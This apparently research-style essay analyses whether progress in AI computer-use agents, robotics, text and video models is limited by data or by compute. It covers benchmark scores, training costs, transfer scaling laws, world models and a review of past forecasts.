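Companies that sell demonstrations and environments profit when customers believe that data is the bottleneck, so their estimates of the shortage deserve less weight than published costs and experiments. The $32,000 figure for OpenCUA comes from researchers who were not selling the data. It is evidence that a useful collection of short tasks can be cheap, but little evidence of what experts charge for demonstrations of long professional tasks. Academic researchers also benefit from a shortage, though less,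 because it makes the data sets they release more valuable. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both stress the scarcity of data in their introductions, but their comparisons between models are better evidence of it.

### Practice in copied software

Building an environment takes about the same work however many times agents use it, and each new attempt in reinforcement learning needs only computing power. *SCALECUA* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named data set, reports training three small open models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program generated together with their checks. The models scored between 66.5% and 68.7% on OSWorld. A year earlier, OpenCUA's largest model, with 72 billion parameters, had reached 45.0% on the verified version. Although OSWorld 2.0's builders had trouble with generated tasks, shorter ones can evidently still be useful for training.

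Part of that improvement comes from starting the training with newer models. Two of them, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5, are later generations of the Qwen models that Wang and colleagues used, and Qwen's developers may have already trained them on computer use. The difference between 45.0% and 68.7% therefore does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

Short tasks also take fewer resources to attempt than they used to. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers over 30,000 automatically scored tasks, about 80 times as many as OSWorld had. Its copies of the OSWorld desktop need far fewer resources because they run without virtual machines.

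Attempts at long tasks are expensive. One attempt at an OSWorld 2.0 task cost about $25.50 with GPT-5.5 and $72.40 with Claude Opus 4.8. With 16 attempts per task, as in the mathematics training described earlier, a single pass would cost between $400 and $1,160 per task. A laboratory that runs its own model pays less, but the attempts would still soon cost more than building the task.

At such prices, recording a person may even be cheaper. Dividing the cost per attempt by the share of tasks completed gives about $350 per success for Claude Opus 4.8 and about $50 for MiniMax M3, a much weaker but cheaper model. A person at $50 an hour would finish the median task for $80. This comparison is biased toward the agents, because they succeed mostly on the shorter tasks. Human demonstrations of long workflows could therefore remain worth buying well after short tasks no longer need them.

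### Scores in late 2026

Agents have overtaken the human score of 72.36% on the short tasks, the median of which takes a person only about two minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% on OSWorld-Verified in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by June 2026. By September, several developers had reported scores above the human level, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026). The margin is approximate because the human score comes from the original tasks, before the repairs.

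Results on OSWorld 2.0 are very different. At its launch in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. It earned 54.8% of the available partial credit, so it often did much of the work without finishing. Agents did best on tasks that take a person under 45 minutes and completed none that take over 163 minutes. Later scores may not be comparable because the test has changed and researchers use different parts of it. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, uses the August release and only the 82 tasks that run offline, and reports partial credit alongside full completion.

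Clicking in the right place is no longer the main difficulty for agents. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, they now lose track of instructions, overlook an email that arrives mid-task, guess when they should ask the user, and submit work without checking it. They used less than 7% of their steps to recover from errors. Allowing more steps did not help GPT-5.5, which completed about 14% of the tasks whether it could take 150, 300 or 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more tasks but produced six times as many tokens. Because the models differ, this comparison does not show how much the extra inference compute contributed.

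### What produced the gains

For open models in 2025, training data specific to computer use made the largest measurable difference. Before training on such data, Qwen2.5-VL scored 3.9% on OSWorld-Verified with 32 billion parameters and 5.0% with 72 billion, so more than doubling its size added about one point. OpenCUA's training raised these scores to 34.8% and 45.0%. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on websites, where their 3-billion-parameter model scored 33.1% on the revised WebArena tasks, compared with 14.4% for the 72-billion-parameter model without such training.

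OpenCUA's training combined recorded demonstrations with general text and pictures, exercises in locating buttons, and reasoning written by Claude. The whole gain of 30 to 40 points can therefore be attributed to more data only if data includes what a stronger model wrote. Removing the general text lowered performance slightly, which suggests that most of the gain came from the other parts.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues separated skill at pointing from general ability. They tested GPT-4o alone, their own 7-billion-parameter model alone, and a combination in which GPT-4o decided what to do and the smaller model found where on the screen to do it.

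| Test | GPT-4o alone | ScaleCUA-7B alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (Ubuntu) | 10.1% | 15.0% | 28.1% |
| Windows | 3.5% | 20.7% | 36.6% |
| Android | 21.6% | 27.2% | 48.3% |
| Revised WebArena tasks | 3.3% | 37.7% | 35.1% |

On desktops and phones, combining GPT-4o with the specialised model worked much better than using either alone. GPT-4o could plan but lacked experience with screens, while the specialised model could operate a screen but planned less well, so better data and a better general model both raised the score. On the websites, adding GPT-4o to the specialised model didn't help, and all of the improvement over GPT-4o came from data specific to the task. The websites also benefited longest from more data. Their scores kept rising almost in a straight line, whereas improvement on most of the other tests had largely levelled off by the time the researchers used three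 quarters of their collection.

These results don't show whether demonstrations or computing power brought more improvement per dollar, but OpenCUA's figures allow a rough comparison. Going from 7,000 to 27,000 demonstrations added 8.7 points, and at $1.41 each the extra 20,000 would cost about $28,000. Going from a 7-billion-parameter model to a 32-billion-parameter one, both trained on the same 38,000 demonstrations, raised the score by 8.2 points, from 26.6% to 34.8%. By the usual approximation, the larger model took about 10²² more FLOP to train, which would cost about $14,000 on the chip from the earlier examples at $2 an hour.

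By this calculation, buying compute was at least as worthwhile as buying demonstrations. But the two comparisons start from different scores and different base models, and the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models followed different training plans. The larger base model also took far more compute to pre-train. Wang and colleagues did not have to pay for that because Qwen's developers give the model away, but a developer who did would reach a different answer.

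The original diagnosis of "data-limited" was correct in that models trained only on web pages lacked examples of people using software, and making the models larger did not supply them. But developers filled much of that gap with computing power. People recorded a fairly small number of demonstrations and built the environments, and developers then used computing power to produce much of the remaining data, by having models write out reasoning, label videos and make practice attempts. For short tasks in software that somebody has already copied, a developer in late 2026 can get more practice data by running more attempts, so these tasks look increasingly compute-limited.

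The commercial agents' rise from about 12% to over 80% cannot be divided up in this way. Their developers changed the base models, training data, reinforcement learning and amount of reasoning per step all at once, and have not published experiments that vary one at a time. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes from the agents' mistakes that further progress depends less on larger models or longer runs than on better memory and error correction. The mistakes show what the agents lack, but not how to provide it. Long demonstrations, more practice on long tasks or a stronger general model might each teach an agent to check its work, and the paper includes no training experiments that compare them.

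## Why a diagnosis goes out of date

Short computer-use tasks have gone from data-limited to increasingly compute-limited, and other tasks can change in the same way. A task can stop being data-limited because somebody buys or makes the missing data, the skill transfers from other training, algorithms learn more from each example, or a learned simulator replaces the real world in training. There is some warning before each of these changes.

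### Buying or making the data

OpenAI has reportedly begun to address the shortage in Davidson's spreadsheet example, where there were no recordings of experts building financial models. According to press reports cited in Davidson's Forethought essay, the company's Project Mercury paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. At that rate, 100 people working 160 hours a month would cost $2.4 million a month, far less than the tens of billions that AI companies spend on compute.

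Recruitment like this is an early public sign that a shortage may be ending, because experts have to do the work before a model can train on it. The professions that data companies are hiring are a more useful sign than total sales of data. Mercor, a marketplace for expert workers, reportedly reached gross revenue of about $2 billion a year by mid-2026, but Davidson warns that such figures include platform margins, ordinary crowdwork and customers outside the AI laboratories.

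### Transfer from other training

A model can also learn much of a skill from data about something else. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained some models only on Python code and others on ordinary text first and then on Python. For each model that started with text, they calculated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without the text. They called this amount the effective data transferred.

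For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the effective data transferred was about 1,000 times the Python it had actually seen, or 300 million characters. Across many model sizes and amounts of Python, the results roughly followed

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of Python used and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. A model ten times larger therefore transfers 2.4 times as much, while ten times as much Python raises the transfer by a factor of only 1.5. The formula is approximate. For the 40-million-parameter model it gives about 140 million characters, half the figure above.

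Models trained only on a small amount of Python stopped improving as they grew, but models pre-trained on text first kept improving. Pre-training made extra compute useful again on a task that had been limited by data. Training settings may explain part of the difference, because Hernandez and colleagues used settings chosen for large text collections. Kim and colleagues later found that, with stronger weight decay, models trained on little text kept improving as they grew. When Python was plentiful, the smallest models did better without pre-training.

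Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, examined how much of a task more pre-training can cover. He took 15 snapshots from the training of one model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained each snapshot further on small samples from five data sets, and fitted

L = (A/p^α + G)/f^β + E

Here p is the number of pre-training steps, f is the amount of task data, E is the loss floor and G is the transfer gap. Even with unlimited pre-training, the loss stays G/f^β above the floor, and only more task data can reduce that difference.

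The gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for an encyclopedia about an invented universe. By these constants, unlimited further pre-training after the last snapshot would have removed about a fifth of the remaining reducible loss on the papers but only 2% on the encyclopedia, so a better model of the invented universe would have required more text about it.

A small gap doesn't always mean transfer works well. Barnett found a smaller gap for a cat's genome (0.55) than for a statistics textbook (1.31), probably because the genome contains little that a model can learn. He also tested only one model size, so his results can't confirm the earlier study's finding that larger models transfer more.

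Later studies treat transfer as an exchange rate between kinds of data. *ATLAS* (2025) counts text in other languages towards the effective data for a target language, with a separate rate for each of several chosen languages and a discount for repeated text. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) does the same for medical scans. At a hypothetical rate of 0.2, every 1,000 scans of one kind would be worth 200 of another. The rate in the opposite direction can differ.

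Transfer also occurs in reinforcement learning. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a model trained on three sets of simulated robot tasks, and its success rate on a fourth set, which it had not yet trained on, rose from 0.4% to 39.0%. All four sets belong to the same benchmark, so the fourth differed only modestly from the others.

The earliest sign of transfer is a rising score on a task nobody trained the model to do. A developer can also test for transfer by fine-tuning a small and a large pre-trained model on the same few examples. If the large one does much better, general pre-training is replacing some of the task data.

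### Learning more from each example

Davidson estimates that language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. This suggests that better algorithms could learn from far less data, but the savings measured so far, such as those from Kim and colleagues' ensembles and from EfficientZero on Atari games, are much smaller.

Davidson says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved. He considers in-context learning more promising, where a model learns a skill from examples in its input without changing its parameters. In-context learning already needs far fewer examples than training does, but it is less flexible than human learning and works over shorter periods.

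Ordinary benchmarks hide gains in sample efficiency because developers may use as much data as they like. Tests that fix the amount of data, such as two hours of Atari play or 200 million tokens of text, show them directly. Before changing a diagnosis because of such a gain, a developer should check that it also appears with more data and on other tasks.

### Simulators learned from video

A world model is a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras will show after each movement. It learns from recordings, so engineers don't have to write equations for friction or soft materials. While the robot's control program is training, it selects a movement and the world model generates the next images. Another model then classifies the attempt as a success or failure, and that result is the reward for reinforcement learning.

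Four papers from the second half of 2026 report that this kind of practice improved real robots: *WorldSample*, *Achieve What You Imagined*, *Physical Canvas* and *WEVO*. The table gives the robots' average success rates.

| Paper | Real tasks | Compared with | Without world model | With world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WorldSample* | 5 | Practice on the real robot | 56% | 82% |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* | 4 | Imitation only | 43.4% | 75.1% |
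| *Physical Canvas*, stronger controller | 4 | Imitation only | 59.1% | 70.8% |
| *WEVO* | 3 | Practice on the real robot | 48% | 75% |

The comparison in *WEVO* is especially useful because both methods used the same recordings from the real robot. The world model then allowed 480 more practice attempts without the robot. As training continued, success in the world model and on the robot rose together, while success in a conventional simulator barely changed on two tasks and fell on the third. The averages come from 20 trials per task, or 29 and 45 successes out of 60, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

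World models still depend on real recordings. The video model in *WorldSample* predicted the robot's surroundings poorly until the researchers adapted it with data from that robot. The robot then reached 95% success on two tasks with 33% and 50% fewer real steps. Weak controllers also gain less from this practice. In *Physical Canvas*, a weaker controller improved only from 11.2% to 19.1% and still failed every attempt at two of the four tasks, perhaps because it had few successes during practice to learn from.

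The quality of the world model matters too. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares two world models under the same procedure. WorldSync improved results on all four real tasks. With Ctrl-World, box packing stayed at 40% and pen collection fell from 72% to 64%, a difference of two attempts out of 25 that may be chance. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that tasks tend to be easier in a world model than in reality, so a high success rate there can be misleading. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), practice in any of seven world models beat imitation alone on two simulated tasks but did not match practice in the original simulator.

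By late 2026, world models had made robot recordings more useful but had not replaced them. A developer can follow this change by tracking how many steps a robot needs to take in the real world to reach a given success rate, and whether scores in the world model still predict scores on the robot. Success on a real task absent from the recordings used to train the world model would be stronger evidence that the data limit is weakening.

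### Better algorithms or better data?

Researchers often divide progress in AI into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which means reaching the same performance with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They based this on published models rather than controlled experiments, so the estimate may include gains from better training data.

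Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains a large part of algorithmic progress, particularly in recent years. His main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all the difference to a larger data set that matches the tested skills more closely. He admits he has no detailed evidence, and suggests testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

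Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and J. Han ran a version of this test in September 2026 and published it as *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They picked one published model recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and compared scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data raised scores as much as using 12 times the compute would, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe raised them as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

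The gains from better data and a newer recipe don't multiply. Patel and Han found that changing both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give about 44-fold. On this measure, the newer recipe added little once the data was better.

The result may not hold for large models. The biggest runs used a fifty-millionth of the compute behind Grok 4, and small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little room for useless text. A frontier model trains on so much text that strict filtering could force it to repeat what remains for dozens of epochs. Patel and Han also think that newer recipes mainly helped by making very large runs possible, a benefit that small runs can't show.

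In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the factor of 22,000 through algorithms. They removed one improvement at a time from a model (an ablation) and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The exception was the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, whose advantage over an older design called the LSTM grew with compute.

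They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers would cut the computing needed by a factor of 352. The later move to the Chinchilla balance of model size and text would cut it by a factor of 3.7, and the other changes together by 2.6. Combined, these savings come to a factor of about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

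The main objection to Millidge's claim is that two algorithmic changes that become more valuable with scale account for most of the explained gain. But the experiments did not vary the training data, so they could not have detected a gain from better data. The remaining factor of 6.5 isn't an upper limit on that gain, because these calculations use loss, while Millidge's claim is about scores on tests of skill.

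The algorithmic estimate also depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes in a review of the evidence that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the trend has to hold over about five more orders of magnitude of compute. The review cites an annual gain of 2.23-fold from an earlier version of the paper. The current version gives 2.1-fold, which halves the total gain over eleven years.

The two experiments disagree less than their titles suggest. Gundlach and colleagues start in 2012, so they include the arrival of the Transformer in 2017. Patel and Han start in 2019 and compare only Transformers. Both found modest savings from changes to the Transformer itself, by factors of 2.6 and 3.7. The Transformer's arrival may therefore have produced most of the gain before 2019, and better data may have mattered more since then. Testing this would require repeating Patel and Han's experiment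 with much larger models.

Epoch AI's review concludes that both better data and scale-dependent algorithms matter. It notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. However, some estimates that exclude models trained on synthetic data or on a stronger model's output still show very fast progress.

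A developer who sees a jump in efficiency should check whether the training data also changed. Most of the data sets that Patel and Han compared are different selections from the same web archive. Better selection can make a fixed stock of text more useful, but only up to a point, after which the task may become data-limited again.

### When compute outgrows the data

A compute-limited task can become data-limited just because developers keep adding compute. In Hernandez and colleagues' Python experiments, models without pre-training became data-limited once they passed a certain size.

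Davidson, writing in Forethought, believes something similar has begun in the pre-training of leading language models, with limits on the quantity and quality of data already reducing the gains from scaling. He thinks progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good internet text, although reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. He gives no measurements, and the laboratories that could provide them do not publish the necessary experiments.

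A task may have become data-limited if each doubling of model size on the same data lowers the loss by less than the trend from smaller models predicts. Rising loss on held-out text is another warning sign, once the developer has ruled out weak regularisation. When compute grows fivefold a year, it increases tenfold in about 17 months, so a two-year-old measurement may already be out of date.

### Could automated research get around a data shortage?

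If AI systems take over AI research, they might find ways to learn from much less data. Davidson concludes that data shortages would slow but not stop an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without much growth in compute.

He first distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Automated researchers could therefore develop a sample-efficient learning algorithm on digital tasks, reusing the same data across experiments, and then apply it to ordinary jobs. Each job would still need real data, but not much. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce a record of over 300 years of experience.

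Davidson expects two main delays to an intelligence explosion. First, AI systems would understand the new techniques they invent less well than they understand today's techniques, because people have written millions of explanations and programs about today's techniques and none about the new ones. Second, once training data is as good as the best human work, developers can no longer improve it by hiring better experts, so AI systems would have to produce something better themselves. He argues that each delay would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating, and he would be surprised if together they more than doubled the time an intelligence explosion takes.

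He is less confident about the period before AI research is automated, when a lack of examples of skills such as research judgement could cause significant delays. He also accepts that a lack of compute could prevent an intelligence explosion if the best algorithms help only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues report.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist, so even a very efficient algorithm would have nothing to learn from. The internet has plenty of writing about how to negotiate or run a company, but almost no step-by-step records of people doing either. He compares training on such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Simulation wouldn't help where success depends on the preferences of customers or voters, because nobody knows those preferences until people act on them.

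Transformer reports further objections. Tom Reed said that AI research itself depends on unwritten skills. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, gathering enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to use them would fail. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds training environments, said that expert time limits his work because only a limited number of people are skilled enough at attacking AI systems to design good tests of their defences. His company sells this work, so he has an interest in describing it as scarce. Dwarkesh Patel expects developers to need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field.

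Both sides accept that today's models generalise poorly and that AI will need some real-world data. They disagree about whether researchers can recognise a good general learning algorithm without large amounts of that data. Davidson thinks they can develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, test it on very different digital tasks, and confirm the result on a few real ones. Reed doubts that anyone can tell which of two learning algorithms is better without a varied set of real problems. As an example of misleading tests, he notes that on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept.

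The evidence so far is mixed on whether a method that works on one task will work on others. Self-play carried over from Go to chess and shogi but was not enough for StarCraft. Xu and colleagues' method of hiding words also worked on computer code, whereas Kim and colleagues' strong weight decay did not help an existing model learn mathematics. People designed all these methods, so the results are little evidence of what automated researchers might find.

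Developers could test Davidson's premise before AI research is automated. They could take a method that reduces the data needed for mathematics and code, apply it unchanged to tasks involving specialised accounting software and a robot arm, and measure how many fewer examples each task needs. Davidson's premise would gain support if methods chosen on digital tasks repeatedly reduced the data needed for the new ones by as much. If researchers had to redesign the methods for each new kind of task, the need for real-world data would last much longer, as Reed expects.

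## From the diagnosis to an expectation of what improves first

A diagnosis applies to the next purchase at today's scale, so it doesn't show by itself which tasks will be much better in three years. A forecaster can get from one to the other in five steps:

1. State which resource limits the task, and how good the evidence is.
2. Project how fast that resource will grow.
3. Convert the growth into a gain on the task, using a formula fitted to that task if one exists.
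4. Widen the range to allow for the ways the limit may move.
5. Write down, with a date, a result that would prove the expectation wrong.

### Sixty-four times the compute

Suppose a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, a little slower than the recent trend at the frontier. After three years the developer has 64 times as much. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives the resulting loss, again starting from Chinchilla, both when the training text grows with compute and when it stays at 1.4 trillion tokens.

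| Time | Compute | Loss, text grows in step | Loss, text frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1.974 | 1.974 |
| After three years | 64 times | 1.892 | 1.912 |
| After six years | 4,096 times | 1.853 | 1.897 |

In the first three years, the developer with frozen text gets 76% of the improvement that growing text would have allowed. This share falls to 38% in the next three years. A data shortage can go almost unnoticed for years before progress falls well behind. Overfitting would make the losses with frozen text somewhat worse than the table shows.

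An error in the growth rate of compute affects the forecast less than a shift in the data limit. If compute grew threefold or fivefold a year, it would be 27 or 125 times as large after three years, and the loss with growing text would fall by 0.070 or 0.090 instead of 0.082. Kim and colleagues estimated that better methods could make a small data set as useful as one about five times as large. If that held here, the loss with frozen text would be 1.878 after three years, lower than with growing text and the old methods. A sensible range for the loss with frozen text is therefore about 1.88 to somewhat above 1.91. A loss above 1.94 in a well-tuned model would prove the expectation wrong, because the gain would be less than about half of what was predicted.

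The conversion is different for reinforcement learning. On the steeper of Khatri and colleagues' curves, if compute grew fourfold a year, a model halfway to its ceiling would reach 94% of the possible gain after one year and 99% after about 20 months.

### From loss to usable skill

The conversion is the least reliable of the five steps, because it predicts a model's loss, while users care about its skills. Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, but it scored 7.6 percentage points higher on the MMLU exam questions. A straight line through those two models would put the score at about 92% after three years of growth in text and at 103%, which is impossible, after six.

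More data points help only a little. In *First principles on AI scaling*, the blogger dynomight compared models' errors with their accuracy on BigBench, a large collection of language tasks. Accuracy seemed to rise sharply once the error fell below about 0.5, but dynomight was highly uncertain about the fit because it was based on so little information. A forecaster who relied on such a curve could miss a sudden improvement or predict one that never comes.

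A system that scores well on tests may still not do useful work well. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports each system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the systems to a new hire or outside contractor who lacks an established employee's background knowledge. Most jobs are also messier than METR's tasks because they involve other people and goals that no program can score, and agents did worse on messier tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* points out that reliability is another obstacle. If an agent succeeds only half the time, someone has to check which of its attempts worked.

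For these reasons, a forecast of when people will use a skill should give a much wider range than a forecast of loss, which can be fairly narrow.

### Expectations for six kinds of task

The table applies the procedure to the tasks examined so far. The pace entries are judgements, because only text has a formula that covers both model size and data at anything near the required scale.

| Task | Present limit | Growth of that resource | Expected pace | Sign that would change the entry |
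|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | Text and compute together | Compute four to five times a year; web text 0% to 10% | Steady, then slower as models outgrow the text | A fivefold saving in text that holds at 100 billion tokens |
| Games with exact simulators | Compute | As fast as developers buy chips | Fast wherever somebody pays for it | Self-play that stalls without human games |
| Mathematics and code | Compute early in a run, suitable problems later | Compute as for text; supply of hard problems unknown | Fast, in bursts | New problems that raise scores more per dollar than longer runs |
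| Video generation | Compute for general appearance; examples for rare events and control | Compute as for text, less the chips that go to other products | Fast for appearance, slow for physics and control | Higher licence fees, or large models that overfit on repeated footage |
| Web and computer-use agents | Increasingly compute for short tasks; unsettled for long ones | Public scored short tasks up about 80-fold in two years; few long ones | Little left to gain on short tests; slower on long work | Practice on long tasks that costs less per success than human demonstrations |
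| Robot manipulation | Data, chiefly variety of objects and places | Largest reported collection up about 3.7-fold in eleven months | Fast on practised tasks, slow towards reliability in new places | World-model practice that works on tasks absent from the recordings |

Data-limited tasks don't necessarily improve slowly. In robotics, for example, the largest reported collection of recordings has grown about as fast as training compute, though its size at each date is a different company's own count. According to the Tsinghua study's prediction, placing a computer mouse with a score of 0.99 would take 37 times as many pairs of places and objects. If the variety of the recordings grew fourfold a year, reaching that number would take about 2.6 years. But hours are easier to add than variety, and a company that kept recording the same kitchens would take much longer to reach it.

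METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) offers a partial check on the pace of improvement. It estimated time horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks and from data on Tesla's driving system. In mathematics, science questions and programming, horizons were doubling every two to six months. Computer-use agents had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but these were growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's driving system doubled only about every 20 months.

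The driving result fits the diagnosis, since useful new examples on the road are rare and expensive. The computer-use result fits less well. In early 2025, computer-use agents still lacked examples of people using software, yet they improved about as fast as models did in mathematics. The shortage explains why they started so far behind, but it would have been wrong to predict slow progress from it. METR warns that its estimate for computer use is especially uncertain because it had few benchmarks and only overall scores for them.

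### Forecasts made between 2020 and 2024

Forecasters have relied on the distinction between data and compute since at least 2020, so we can check its record. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), at OpenAI, reported that models of images, video, mathematics, and images paired with text all improved smoothly with size and compute. These results suggested that more compute would produce better video, and later models from OpenAI, Meta and others showed that it did.

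The same research suggested that data would soon matter more. In *the scaling “inconsistency”*, the blogger nostalgebraist described an expected switch to a trend in which "dataset size, not model size, is the active constraint on performance". The post compares a law for the best loss on a given compute budget with a law for the best loss with a given data set. Extended far enough, the compute law predicts losses lower than the data law allows, so the compute law must eventually fail.

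Training data did become more important, but partly because developers learned from Hoffmann and colleagues to use more of the text that already existed. The forecast was right about the size of training sets, which is distinct from the world's supply of text.

OpenAI acted on a similar judgement when it gave up robotics. In 2021, its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that "we can make a gigantic progress whenever we have access to data", and that a lack of data was holding robotics back (VentureBeat, *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*). He estimated that pre-training improved intelligence 100 times more cheaply than the team's self-generated data and reinforcement learning. Language models then advanced much faster than robot hands, as he expected. Robots improved later, after other companies had paid for hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings, which also supports his diagnosis.

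Forecasts of when text would run out did worse. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues gave a median date of mid-2024 for high-quality text running out, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to late 2025. That interval has passed without a slowdown in training compute, and the group has since moved the date to 2028. They had called their own assumptions "unrealistic" because these included no major innovations in data efficiency. They also gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, and it is too early to judge that forecast.

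Another widely read warning from 2022, nostalgebraist's *chinchilla's wild implications*, used Hoffmann and colleagues' faulty constants, as Besiroglu and colleagues point out. A forecaster can therefore identify a real limit but exaggerate it because of a fitting error in a paper the forecast relies on.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), used the forecasting method closest to the procedure above. He extrapolated growth in compute, data and benchmark scores, and expected superhuman programming, hacking and mathematics by 2030. He expected physical skills to come later because "it is much more expensive to collect data in physical domains than digital domains". He gave a 40% chance that by 2030 a general-purpose model could assemble a scale-model Ferrari on its own.

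Steinhardt has the order right so far. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* names coding, cybersecurity and mathematics as the fields where AI is strongest, and describes AI finding software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades. The dates Steinhardt predicted are still more than three years away. He also gave a second reason for the order, arguing that evolution adapted people to physical tasks and so made them harder for AI to outperform there.

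In 2024, Epoch AI examined what would stop training runs from growing fourfold a year until 2030. It judged that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by then, and expected electricity to run short first, then chips, and data later. Such a run would use 400 times as much compute as the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model. Fourfold annual growth would reach that size in a little over four years, so the forecast remains on schedule, although laboratories now disclose too little to confirm it. The forecast was about how large runs could be, and a feasible run may still bring less improvement than earlier ones did.

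Judging by these forecasts, the distinction has been more useful for predicting which tasks improve first than for predicting when they improve. But six or seven forecasts are too few to establish a success rate, and people remember the ones that turned out to be interesting.

### Other explanations for the order

Commercial demand seems to explain how much effort a task receives better than it explains how much the task improves with that effort. Laboratories may first improve whatever sells best, and demand for language models grew explosively in 2026, particularly for coding and agents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But programs mastered Go and chess with little market for them, while driving and household robots improved slowly despite a potentially enormous market.

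Ease of measurement is harder to separate from the diagnosis. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve through reinforcement learning. An automatic score lets researchers see progress and also lets them use computing power for practice, so ease of measurement and the diagnosis both predict fast progress in mathematics and code. Google's robot arms help to separate the two, because progress was slow even though a program scored every grasp, which suggests that cheap attempts matter as well as cheap scoring.

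The choice of benchmarks can also distort the record of which skills have improved. METR suggests that researchers may tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in the benchmarks it studied. If models have barely improved at such work, comparing benchmarks would not show it.

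Longer reasoning explains part of the recent gains. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance with a language model has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, so developers can afford many more tokens per answer. This helps with tasks where a model can think for minutes and check its work, but does little for a robot that must react within a fraction of a second. A forecast based only on training compute would miss these gains, so forecasters should project inference compute separately.

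Laboratories' choices are the hardest explanation to separate from the diagnosis, because the diagnosis influences them. OpenAI moved its robotics researchers to fields with more data, so those fields then had more researchers too. Zaremba said on a podcast quoted by VentureBeat that he would probably have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company. Forecasts based on the diagnosis are therefore partly self-fulfilling, and they can fail when somebody pays for the missing data. Comparing tasks with equal budgets would separate the effect of data from the effect of laboratories' choices, but the leading laboratories don't publish their spending by task.

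### If compute grows more slowly

All these expectations depend on computing power continuing to grow at roughly the present rate. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of AI scaling, argued in 2025 that this would be hard to sustain after about 2028. He estimated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. Cheaper computing accounted for a factor of about 1.4, and higher spending for the rest.

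On that path, one training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought $770 billion would be unaffordable unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stopped growing, computing power would grow only by the factor of 1.4 a year. It would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and repeating that increase would take another 22 years, until 2050.

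Text would run short at about the same time. Many newer models use only a small share of their parameters for each token, which saves compute but requires more text. Nesov calculated that such a model, trained with the compute available in 2028 or 2029, would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens. That is more than four times the effective stock of text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. He also doubted that reinforcement learning would make up for the shortage, since it may mostly bring out skills the model already gained in pre-training.

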